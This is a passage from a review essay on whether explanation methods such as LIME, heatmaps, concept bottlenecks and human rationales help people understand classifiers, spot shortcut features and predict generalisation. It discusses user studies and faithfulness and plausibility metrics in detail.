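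Xuan and colleagues conclude that people most over-interpret the explanations they understand most easily. The evidence for this is mixed. People over-interpreted counterfactuals less than the two charts, and they rated counterfactuals as harder to understand. But they also rated the whole model as hard to understand, and the regression found no significant difference between the whole model and either chart on the questions left open. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder to judge. The evidence is stronger that understanding what an explanation shows does little to prevent over-interpretation. Participants who did well on statements the explanation settled did no better on those it left open.

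Using a comprehension test to approve an explanation is a problem because a reader can pass the test and still misunderstand the classifier. For example, a reader of LIME's highlights for "Cold pizza, Leeds" could correctly report that "Leeds" counted towards "complaint" and then wrongly conclude that the classifier treats "Leeds" the same way in every review.

### Concepts that people can check

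Another approach is to build a classifier with readable intermediate steps. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-defined concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the category from those concepts alone. In some versions, users can correct a concept with a slider and watch the prediction change. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of such models with 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, and 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease.

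The lay participants played Blackjack while a network suggested moves from images of the cards. Its concepts included the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. One version of the network predicted the best move for 99% of test images. The researchers had trained the other version on aces and sevens in a different style, so it misread those cards and was right 81% of the time. There were eight groups of about 13 people. The table compares the groups that saw only a suggested move with those that also saw the concepts.

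| Network | Display | Agreed with the network | Chose the best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate | Move only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| | Move and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| 81% accurate | Move only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| | Move and concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Concepts raised both agreement and correct play, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.036 and p = 0.042 in one-sided tests). They may have helped because players could check them. If the display gives a hand's value as 20 and the cards add up to 14, the player knows to ignore the advice. But people also agreed more often with the worse network, which still gave good advice most of the time, so their play might have improved just because they followed its advice more often.

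Only 23 of the 52 lay participants who had the sliders used them. When they did, they were more likely to end up agreeing with the network, but did not play significantly better. Furby and colleagues see a risk of overtrust in this. They also found that correcting a concept often failed to improve the network's prediction, because the network did not weigh the concepts as people did. In the skin disease study, only 14 of the 93 changes altered the predicted diagnosis.

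The doctors and trainees each diagnosed ten images, on which the network was right 70% of the time. They agreed with its first answer in 77.5% of cases, so they must have accepted at least a quarter of its wrong answers, even if they accepted every right one. All of them saw concepts, so the experiment can't show whether the concepts caused this agreement. Furby and colleagues suggest that experts treat a model as a second opinion, while lay people may follow it when they are unsure. The two studies used different tasks as well as different participants, so unlike the numerals experiment, they do not isolate the effect of expertise.

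Other attempts to give people more control have had similar results. Furby and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nguyen and others in which people labelled images with a classifier's help. Those who could choose which parts of an image the classifier used were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who simply saw its predictions. Participants often agreed with the classifier whether or not it was correct.

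### Do people prefer the explanations that help?

Workers in Jeyakumar's study strongly preferred similar examples to heatmaps for photographs. In the Bayesian Teaching experiment, examples helped people predict the network's answers when it was right, and heatmaps helped when it was wrong. Someone whose job is to catch errors may therefore do better with heatmaps, even though they are less popular, but will also raise more false alarms.

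In the leaf study, however, examples did help people reject wrong suggestions. These examples included rival species, a kind of comparison that did not convince players of the drawing game. Showing a classifier's limits may make an explanation less pleasing but more useful, though this is only a guess because the two studies used different tasks.

People's preferences are sometimes a better guide when they compare explanations of the same kind. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues found that people slightly preferred the examples chosen by Bayesian Teaching to random ones and strongly preferred them to misleading ones. "Helpful" here meant pointing towards the network's answer, so the result doesn't show that people can pick out examples that expose an error. In the leaf study, participants who saw photographs rated a simple grid as more helpful than a web of connected leaves, but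 their decisions were about equally good with both.

Helpfulness ratings can also reflect how easy the task feels. Ford and Keane's participants rated examples as most helpful (4.77 out of 5) when the classifier had read an Arabic numeral correctly, which they could have judged without help. When it misread a numeral, the average rating was 3.71 for Kannada and 3.49 for Arabic, although participants spotted far fewer of the Kannada errors.

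People say they would give up some accuracy to have an explanation. Kim and colleagues asked their HIVE participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. The average answers ranged from 6.2% to 10.9%, depending on the setting. Suppose the model without explanations makes 10 errors in 100 predictions and the one with explanations makes 18. To match the first model's accuracy, users of the second would have to correct eight of its 18 errors without rejecting any right answers. The explanations in the Bayesian Teaching experiment increased the share of errors that people foresaw by 11 percentage points, which would be about two of the 18. They also made people doubt more of the right answers.

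## Can lay people tell from explanations which classifier generalises?

Choosing a classifier requires judging how well it will do on inputs that nobody has collected yet. Spotting errors in single predictions isn't enough for that. The most encouraging evidence that lay people can make this judgement comes from experiments in the paper that introduced LIME, a method that finds influential words by deleting words and recording how the output changes.

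### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues used the internet discussions in which "Posting", a word from the message headers, indicates the atheism category. They trained one classifier on the original messages and another on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many words that would not generalise. To test both classifiers on text from other sources, they collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism.

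| Training data | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier trained on the original messages had the higher held-out accuracy but generalised worse. It misclassified about 700 of the 1,638 web pages, compared with about 510 for the other classifier.

The participants were crowd workers without expertise in machine learning. Each saw six messages, with the classifiers' explanations side by side and up to six influential words marked in each explanation. They then chose the classifier they thought would do best in the real world. Two of the four groups of 100 people saw LIME's explanations, and the other two saw those of a simpler "greedy" method, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes and then shows the deleted words. Within each pair, one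 group saw randomly chosen messages and the other saw messages chosen to represent the classifiers' behaviour.

Ribeiro and colleagues report that people did well in all four groups, but better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with selected messages than with random ones. Singh's slides on this work, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, give a success rate of 89% for LIME with selected messages. Chance variation with 100 people is about six points either way, so this is far better than guessing.

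The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how many people would have chosen correctly from the messages alone. Probably few would have. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study by Groce and others in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on data from the same collection and still missed its serious problems.

### Selecting the messages

The selection procedure tries to cover the words that matter most often without showing the same ones repeatedly. It gives each word $j$ an importance score,

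$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the size of the word's weight in the explanation of message $i$, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. A set of messages is worth the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of its explanations. The procedure starts with the most valuable message and keeps adding the one that contributes the most new importance. This shortcut always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

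Suppose LIME has explained four of the pizza chain's reviews. Two explanations contain "Leeds" and "cold", one contains only "Leeds" and one only "late", and every weight is 1. The scores are 1.73 for "Leeds" (√3), 1.41 for "cold" (√2) and 1 for "late". If the manager has time for two reviews, the procedure first picks one with "Leeds" and "cold", whose scores add up to 3.15. The other reviews with "Leeds" would add nothing, so it then picks the one with "late". A random pair would include "late" only half the time.

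In the experiment with two classifiers, the procedure alternated between them, so that the six messages covered both.

### Removing the bad words

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether lay people could repair the worse classifier. Ten crowd workers each saw ten messages, with up to ten influential words marked in each, and chose words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, without the words that worker chose, which produced ten new classifiers. They showed each new classifier's explanations to five more people, who also chose words to delete. Retraining then produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

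Each person took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three people behind each final classifier spent just under 11 minutes on it in total. They removed about 200 words when the procedure selected the messages and 157 when the messages were chosen at random. They largely agreed on which words to remove, with at least half the workers choosing 174 of the 200 and all of them choosing 68.

Average accuracy on the web pages rose from 57.3%, and rose more with selected messages than with random ones. Ribeiro and colleagues plot the gain without giving a figure, but describe the final classifiers as generalising "much better". The workers did not know the web pages existed. They only had to decide whether a word had anything to do with Christianity or atheism, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

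The classifiers in both experiments were support vector machines, not neural networks. Their inputs were the words in each message, so explanations made of words suited them well.

### The same task with neural networks

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, had lay people repair neural classifiers trained on the same kind of messages. Just before its output, each network condensed a text into 30 internal values, which the researchers call features. The repair worked like this:

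1. For each feature, the researchers traced its value back to the phrases in the training texts that had produced it, and drew these phrases as a word cloud.
2. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the category it suited, or answered that it could be either.
3. If the majority disagreed with the way the network used a feature, the researchers switched that feature off.
4. They retrained the network's last layer without it.

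On average, this switched off about 14 of the 30 features. The researchers measured performance with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the categories. The score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as Keith and Schneider, that do not appear on the web pages.

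The workers also helped where the shortcuts were less obvious. In a network trained to tell positive clothing reviews from negative ones, one feature responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", because parents had often written positive reviews. Removing this and five other features improved the average score on reviews of music, restaurants and mixed products, though by less than in the religion task.

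An earlier experiment had a much worse result. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) asked people to pick the more reasonable of two neural networks that had given the same text the same label. Each question showed one text with up to three words or phrases highlighted for each network. Crowd workers compared networks that labelled Amazon product reviews as positive or negative and had macro F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.81. Graduates and postgraduates compared networks that sorted scientific abstracts by field and had scores of 0.94 and 0.85.

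The researchers gave 1 point for a confident correct answer and −1 for a confident wrong one. Unconfident answers gained or lost half a point, and no preference scored 0. In another task, people saw only the highlighted words or phrases and guessed which label a single well-trained network had given. The table shows average scores for four of the nine methods. LRP traces the output back through the network, and Grad-CAM-Text adapts Grad-CAM to text.

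| Highlights | Picking the better network, crowd workers | Picking the better network, graduates | Guessing the label, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| LIME words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| LRP phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM-Text phrases | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 |

No method helped crowd workers pick the better network significantly more than random highlights did. The graduates did somewhat better with LRP phrases, especially when both networks had labelled the text correctly (0.24).

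The words LIME highlighted strongly suggested the network's label to crowd workers, almost as well when the label was wrong (0.64) as when it was right (0.74). But LIME did not help them tell a good network from a worse one. Highlights can therefore make a prediction convincing without giving users any usable information about how well the network generalises.

People also used clues that had little to do with quality. When two explanations made about equal sense, they preferred the one with more highlighted text. They also marked down phrases that started or ended in odd places, such as one that ran from the end of one sentence into the next.

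The weaker network for product reviews was trained on one pass through the data, and the better one on eight. The weaker network probably used much the same sensible words but weighted them less well, so its explanations would have contained no clearly irrelevant word, like "Posting", for participants to notice. Participants also judged from one text at a time, while Ribeiro's participants had six texts to judge from.

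### Four conditions for spotting a shortcut

Conditions in Ribeiro's experiments were favourable in four ways. LIME's explanations were probably faithful to such simple models. Highlighted words could show the flaw, because the flaw was reliance on certain words. The messages on display contained those words, and the workers knew that the words had nothing to do with religion. Each of these conditions fails in some cases.

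**The explanation is faithful.** Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image classifiers, including one that estimated age from hand X-rays. In one version, they pasted a hospital's tag onto all training images of children who had not reached puberty. To check that a classifier relied on the tag, they added it to images the classifier had put in other categories. They counted the classifier as relying on the tag if this changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every planted signal did so less than 10% of the time.

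Heatmaps marked the tag even for sound classifiers, so a user who believed them would reject a good classifier. The researchers measured how visually similar these maps were to an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their scale, identical images score 1 and unrelated photographs score below 0.01. The average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across two sets of X-rays and a set of dog photographs. *Feature salience* (2026), which covers watermarks and the lightness of images, argues more generally that explanations reflect how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

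Unfaithful maps also mislead people in practice. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports tests in which 1,150 crowd workers predicted classifiers' outputs, including one of whether they could detect a bias. Some workers saw a map that marked visually striking parts of the image without using the classifier. These maps made people worse at predicting the outputs than no explanation did.

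**The explanation can express the flaw.** As with the sepia-toned photographs, some flaws have no specific location in the image. A classifier might recognise golden retrievers by the warm evening light in their photographs, and a heatmap that covered the dog would look perfect. Adebayo and colleagues tested a similar case by blurring the background of every training image in one category. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed that a classifier depended on the blur. A method that scores named concepts also performed poorly, even when blur was one of the concepts.

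Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked workers to repair abusive-language classifiers that tended to label harmless texts about women as abusive. The workers' choices switched off 12 of the 30 features, but this increased the gender bias. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers could see both elements in the word cloud, but they could only keep or remove the whole feature. When one person switched off every feature that involved gender, 18 on average, the bias mostly fell. Macro F1 also fell, by 4% on the original data and 1% on a second dataset.

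On a different task, the workers' own choices did reduce bias. The networks had to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses' and often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. After the repair, the gap between men and women in one type of error fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the gap in the other type fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

**The messages people see contain the flaw.** If "Posting" is as common in these messages as in the training data (22%), six random ones will include it at least once about 77% of the time (1 − 0.78⁶), and there were other telltale words to notice. A shortcut found in only 2% of messages would appear in six random ones about 11% of the time. The selection procedure helps with common shortcuts, but it gives rare words little importance and can't show a shortcut that none of the available messages contain.

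Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from classifiers that relied on the hospital tag with heatmaps from sound classifiers, using images without the tag. They concluded that the heatmaps do not reveal the shortcut. However, for three of the four heatmap methods, the average similarity between the two sets was between 0.32 and 0.42, which the researchers' own guideline would mostly describe as weak, so the heatmaps did differ. A user who has only one classifier still can't make this comparison, and nothing in the heatmap would indicate a tag that isn't in the image.

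Word clouds avoid much of this problem because they draw on all the training texts, but someone has to read one for every feature. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' networks had 30 features, while the smaller version of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has 768 at the same stage. The method also worked less well with a different type of network, which reads words in sequence, possibly because the clouds did not accurately show what its features responded to.

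**The viewer knows that the feature is irrelevant.** Almost anyone can see that "Posting" is not evidence of atheism, but other shortcuts are harder to judge. Adebayo and colleagues point out that deciding whether a feature is a shortcut takes expertise in the subject. They mention a real classifier that detected hip fractures partly by the type of scanner used. Most patients would not know whether the type of scanner should matter.

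### When nobody mentions the shortcut

People may also need a reason to look for a shortcut, even one they would recognise as irrelevant. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants reported their own expertise in machine learning, which the researchers checked with three questions, so this was not purely a test of lay people. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale.

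The median ratings with three types of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on a shortcut. With each type of heatmap, most participants who judged the shortcut classifier said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Many evidently noticed that something was odd, but some still recommended the classifier. Participants were firmer in rejecting a classifier trained on wrong labels (medians of 1, 2 and 1), and they overwhelmingly based that decision on its predictions rather than the maps.

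In the shortcut case, two of the three medians dropped by two points, so the heatmaps seem to have made participants doubt the classifier without convincing them to reject it. The abstract's statement that participants "fail to identify defective models" with heatmaps is therefore too strong for this case.

The 2022 study tested directly whether a warning helps, by telling only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, with one of three kinds of explanation or with predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings.

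| What people saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The median rating of the shortcut classifier fell below the middle of the scale only among people who had both a warning and concept scores. Each concept score is for a named feature, so a warned participant could look up the suspected shortcut directly. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations were effective without a warning.

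Still, people who had not been warned gave the shortcut classifier a median rating of 3 if they saw heatmaps or concept scores, compared with 4 if they saw only predictions. The researchers mark these differences as statistically significant. The explanations had some effect, but a median of 3 means that many people would not have stopped the classifier from being used. People who saw influential training examples gave good and bad classifiers the same rating, so the examples seem to have lowered confidence without helping people tell the two apart.

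*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown shortcuts. It proposes scoring explanation methods by comparing their output for classifiers with and without a shortcut. However, people may not notice or understand the differences that the score measures.

Researchers can also make participants suspicious through their instructions. In a user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants look for irrelevant concepts in two types of image classifier. The instructions first tell them that such models learn shortcuts, such as associating wolves with snow, and then ask them to mark concepts that do not focus on the right object. People who succeed after this warning might not notice the same problem in an app that doesn't give one.

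A specific warning also makes the explanation less necessary. Once the pizza chain's manager suspects that the classifier relies on the word "Leeds", the quickest check is to delete it from a few reviews and see whether the labels change.

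## Measurements of explanation quality and generalisation without human judges

Deleting "Leeds" from a review and running the classifier again shows whether the word affects the prediction, without human judges. Researchers use the same idea to score explanations for thousands of inputs. Some scores estimate how plausible an explanation is, and others estimate how faithful it is. If either kind of score were higher for classifiers that generalise better, a developer could use it to choose between classifiers before any data from a new source existed.

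### Overlap with the reasons people give

Plausibility scores measure how closely an explanation matches a human one. For text, annotators mark the words that justify the correct label, and the score compares these with the words in the explanation. The score is a proxy for convincingness because nobody asks readers whether the explanation convinced them.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) describes the usual scores for comparing an explanation with the words an annotator marked. Suppose an annotator marks "cold" and "pizza" in "Cold pizza, Leeds", and LIME marks "cold" and "Leeds". Token F1 combines precision (the share of the explanation's words that the annotator also marked) with recall (the share of the annotator's words that the explanation contains). Both are one half here, so F1 is 0.5. A second score divides the number of words marked by both by the number marked by either, which gives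 1/3. An explanation usually counts as a match only if this second score is above a threshold such as 50%, so LIME's would not count.

The third score, AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve), measures whether the words the annotator marked have the largest weights. LIME's weights are 0.35 for "Leeds", 0.25 for "cold" and 0 for "pizza". One common way to calculate the area is to rank the words by weight and average the precision at each word the annotator marked. Precision is 1/2 at "cold" and 2/3 at "pizza", so the score is 0.58.

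*Disagreeing Rationales* points out that scores based on matching words miss equivalent meanings. If a customer wrote that the pizza was "freezing, stone-cold" and the explanation marked "freezing" while the annotator marked "stone-cold", the overlap would be zero.

### Removing words to test faithfulness

Faithfulness scores need no annotator. Sufficiency measures whether the marked words alone are enough to produce the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction weakens without them. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define both so that higher is better:

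$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(x) - p(r)\bigr)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \max\bigl(0,\; p(x) - p(x \setminus r)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the classifier gives its original answer, $x$ is the whole text, $r$ is the marked words alone, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without them. Some papers report the plain drop $p(x) - p(r)$ as sufficiency, in which case a lower score is better.

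The invented outputs for "Cold pizza, Leeds" from the LIME example are enough to score both sets of words. The classifier gives the whole review a 0.90 probability of being a complaint.

| | LIME: "cold", "Leeds" | Annotator: "cold", "pizza" |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Output with only these words | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Output without these words | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency | 1.00 | 0.70 |
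| Comprehensiveness | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The annotator's words are a perfect match for plausibility but a poor account of the classifier. LIME's words are the reverse.

The last two rows correct for the classifier's output on an empty review. That output is 0.20, so no explanation can have a comprehensiveness above 0.70 or a sufficiency much below 0.30. Normalising stretches these ranges to run from 0 to 1. Without this correction, even an explanation with no words can score highly. Carton and colleagues describe a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and answers "no attack" even for an empty text. For the comment "makes sense. have a good one", an explanation with no words had a sufficiency of 0.971.

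Human reasons often score badly on real classifiers too. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but the annotator's marks left out the title, and sufficiency was 0.005. Carton and colleagues also compared four kinds of model on six datasets. RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model, was the most accurate of the four, but on five of the datasets human reasons were less sufficient for it than for two much simpler models. Someone who picked a model by this score would often have picked a less accurate one.

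The test itself may partly explain that result. Removing words leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data, and a model that is sensitive to grammar may respond to the broken grammar as well as to the missing evidence.

The image versions have the same problem. Deletion removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how fast accuracy falls, while insertion starts from a blank image and adds the same pixels back. Both tests should favour the same heatmaps, but when *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared six heatmap methods on a standard network, Grad-CAM came last on deletion and first on insertion. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that the patches of colour used in place of missing pixels disrupt the network's predictions.

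The proposed alternative is to add a faint copy of the heatmap to the image and measure how much accuracy drops. Plain saliency maps, which show the gradient of the output, ranked first or second on every network. This is unsurprising, because the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the image affects the output fastest. The test may therefore partly measure how well a heatmap works as an attack on the network.

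### Training a classifier to use better evidence

Some training methods push a classifier towards the evidence that a person would use. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, present a related method called ALIGN, which trains two networks in alternation:

1. A small network, the masker, learns to pick out a compact region of each photograph. The region alone should make the classifier confident of the right category, and the rest of the photograph should not.
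2. The classifier learns to label the photograph correctly and, at the same time, to produce a Grad-CAM heatmap that matches the region.

To test generalisation, the researchers trained classifiers on one photograph collection and tested them on others with the same five categories. A classifier trained with ALIGN on LabelMe correctly classified 96.6% of the photographs in Caltech101, compared with 91.9% for the best rival method and 90.0% for ordinary training.

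This is one of ALIGN's best results. The table gives averages over all 12 pairings of the four photograph collections and all 12 pairings of four locations in a second dataset, of wildlife photographs. The comparison includes ordinary training, ALIGN and three other methods.

| | Photograph collections | Wildlife locations |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, ordinary training | 64.6% | 31.1% |
| Average accuracy, ALIGN | 65.9% | 31.8% |
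| Pairings where ALIGN was best of the five | 8 | 1 |
| Pairings where ALIGN did worse than ordinary training | 4 | 6 |

On the wildlife photographs, ALIGN's whole advantage over ordinary training came from one of the 12 pairings, where accuracy rose from 18.8% to 43.0%. On the other 11, ALIGN was 1.5 points behind on average. These figures do not support the abstract's claim that ALIGN "consistently outperforms" its rivals on unfamiliar data.

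ALIGN also doesn't test human plausibility, because the masker learns its regions from the classifier's own confidence rather than from regions marked by people. If every bird in the training photographs sat in a tree, the masker could include the tree. When four volunteers compared the masker's regions with those of a general-purpose program for outlining objects, the masker reportedly won 149 comparisons and lost 115, so its regions were only somewhat more sensible.

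The paper's results also allow a rough check of whether faithfulness scores predict generalisation. Of the five methods trained on LabelMe, SGT had the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness on LabelMe's own test images, but it came second to ALIGN on all three unfamiliar collections. Ordinary training had nearly the best sufficiency and came third each time. Ranking the methods by these scores would have put SGT last, though five methods are too few to establish a pattern.

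In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) used words that human annotators had marked as the reasons social media posts were hateful. Besides the usual training goal, they trained a classifier to respond more strongly to the marked words than to random words from the same post. They trained 30 versions with different balances between the two goals.

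The version with the most plausible explanations gained 1.1 points of AUPRC but lost 0.8 points of accuracy on posts from the same dataset, where the original classifier's accuracy was 84.8%. On HatEval, a different collection of hateful tweets, its accuracy rose by 0.47 points. One would expect a loss on familiar data and a gain elsewhere if the classifier had stopped relying on some shortcut features, and Ribeiro's religion classifiers showed the same pattern on a much larger scale. But the gain on HatEval is small, and Resck and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

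Another version gained slightly less plausibility (0.97 points) but did better on HatEval (1.32 points), though it lost 3.64 points on familiar data. Of the two, the version with more plausible explanations generalised less well.

Making explanations more plausible sometimes lowers accuracy, but not always. Resck and colleagues tried three models on three datasets, and plausibility rose in all nine combinations. Accuracy on familiar data rose slightly in five and fell in four. The worst case was a simple word-based model for hate speech, which gained 7 points of plausibility and lost more than 9 points of accuracy.

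Other work on training with human reasons has had mixed results. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, cite studies that found gains on unfamiliar data and others that found little or none. One of the four language models they tested, BERT, benefited on unfamiliar data, but the results varied with the task and the model. They had expected reasons with good sufficiency scores to help classifiers most, but the scores did not predict how much the reasons helped.

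### Why a training benefit does not make plausibility a predictor

Human-marked reasons give a classifier information that the labels alone do not contain. Even if training on these reasons produced a large and reliable gain, a developer comparing classifiers trained only on labels could not infer from it that the one with more plausible explanations had learned more general patterns.

Suppose the pizza chain trains ten classifiers without marked reasons, and all ten learn the "Leeds" shortcut. Their plausibility scores still differ because some of them give a little weight to "the" and "and". The manager would be ranking them by this harmless difference and would learn nothing about the shortcut. Even so, retraining them with marked reasons could improve all ten.

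When training a model on human reasons improves its accuracy, the gain may not come from the reasons themselves. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) describes earlier work by Shrestha and others, in which models that answer questions about pictures became more accurate when trained to focus on regions marked by people. The improvement persisted when the regions were random, so the extra training goal must have helped in some other way, perhaps by stopping the models from fitting their training data too closely. Ying and colleagues designed a better method, which raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by up to 4.7 points on one dataset. Random regions did not produce this gain, so the human marks contributed to it.

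They then tested prediction directly. For each model they measured accuracy on familiar data, along with several scores for whether it was "right for the right reasons":

- its accuracy when it received only the regions people considered important
- its uncertainty when it received only the unimportant ones
- the stability of its answers when unimportant regions changed

Ying and colleagues used these measurements to predict each model's accuracy on unfamiliar data. The right-reason scores predicted it no better than accuracy on familiar data alone did. The researchers conclude that these scores may be less valuable than people thought, and that nothing yet replaces testing a model on unfamiliar data as well.

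Held-out accuracy is hard to beat as a predictor of how well a model generalises. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for a wide range of models, in tasks that included recognising objects, satellite images and wildlife. The correlation was weaker in some cases, such as a set of tissue images and some artificially distorted photographs. An explanation score would be most valuable in those cases, but it is worth using only if it improves on the prediction from held-out accuracy alone.

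Ying and colleagues also found that, for individual answers, plausible explanations were associated with correct answers only when the explanations were faithful. This makes sense, because a heatmap that doesn't describe the model can't show whether the model used the right part of the input. A plausibility score therefore can't be interpreted until someone has checked faithfulness.

### Faithfulness scores on unfamiliar data

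Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected explanations to become less faithful when a classifier received data from outside its training domain, but they often found the opposite. Faithfulness scores therefore may not be a reliable warning that a classifier is working outside that domain.

They trained BERT on reviews from one source and tested it on two others, using six sources in all. In one case, the F1 score of a model trained on Yelp reviews fell from 96.9 on other Yelp reviews to 86.8 on sentences from film reviews, while the normalised sufficiency of its best explanations rose from 0.32 to 0.45. The explanations had not really improved, because sufficiency rose even more for randomly chosen words, from 0.23 to 0.41, as almost any selection of words had become enough to produce the prediction.

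Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend comparing every score with the score for random words. However, a developer could not rely on the advantage over random words to detect a drop in performance. It shrank from 0.09 to 0.04 in the Yelp example, but the pattern was inconsistent across the whole study. F1 fell in all 12 moves to unfamiliar data, while the best explanation method's advantage in sufficiency rose in six, fell in five and stayed the same in one. When a model trained on film reviews moved to Yelp, its F1 barely changed (from 91.1 to 91.0), yet the advantage dropped from 0.23 to 0.13.

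Faithfulness scores are not meant to measure generalisation, so it is not a defect if they don't. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested two-stage classifiers, which first select words from a text and then predict from those words alone. On unfamiliar data, these classifiers performed about as well as models given the full text.

### Heatmaps that look more sensible

Some training methods make heatmaps look better as a side effect. In adversarial training, developers train a network on images with tiny alterations designed to make it fail. Nielsen and colleagues cite several studies in which these networks' heatmaps looked more plausible, with more of the marked pixels on the object.

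In their own experiments, they tested whether the heatmaps of robust networks are also more faithful. They made networks robust in two other ways, one of which was adding random noise to the training images. Neither produced more faithful heatmaps in general. One type of robust network did better with plain gradient maps, but their test favours these maps.

Robustness also wasn't reliably associated with accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ordinary network classified 84% of held-out images correctly and the noise-trained network 70%. On three sets of medical images, their accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. A robust network does generalise better in one sense, because it copes with noise or deliberate tampering. But it can still rely on a shortcut such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, which is still there when the image is noisy.

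Accurate classifiers can also rely on different evidence from people. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, recorded where people looked while they named or explained the object in a photograph. They treated these gaze maps as explanations of two image classifiers that were about 90% accurate on the same photographs. The gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM heatmaps, so the classifiers relied on somewhat different regions from people. When the researchers adjusted the heatmaps to resemble the gaze maps, plausibility rose, but in most cases faithfulness fell somewhat.

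For programs that locate vehicles in street scenes, by contrast, gaze maps were mostly more faithful than the existing heatmaps, and making heatmaps more human-like improved both their plausibility and faithfulness scores. Perhaps this is because a program can hardly locate a car without using the part of the image that contains it. Across individual images, though, the two scores were only weakly correlated on the insertion test (0.09 for one program and 0.18 for the other) and almost uncorrelated on the deletion test.

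### Heatmaps of randomised networks

An explanation of a network ought to change if the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation, which show crisp outlines of objects, hardly changed when the later layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without learning from data.

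The second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. A large network can memorise such labels, but it does no better than guessing on new pictures. Some methods still produced heatmaps that traced the shape of the digit, so a user would have seen a sensible explanation from a network that had learned nothing general.

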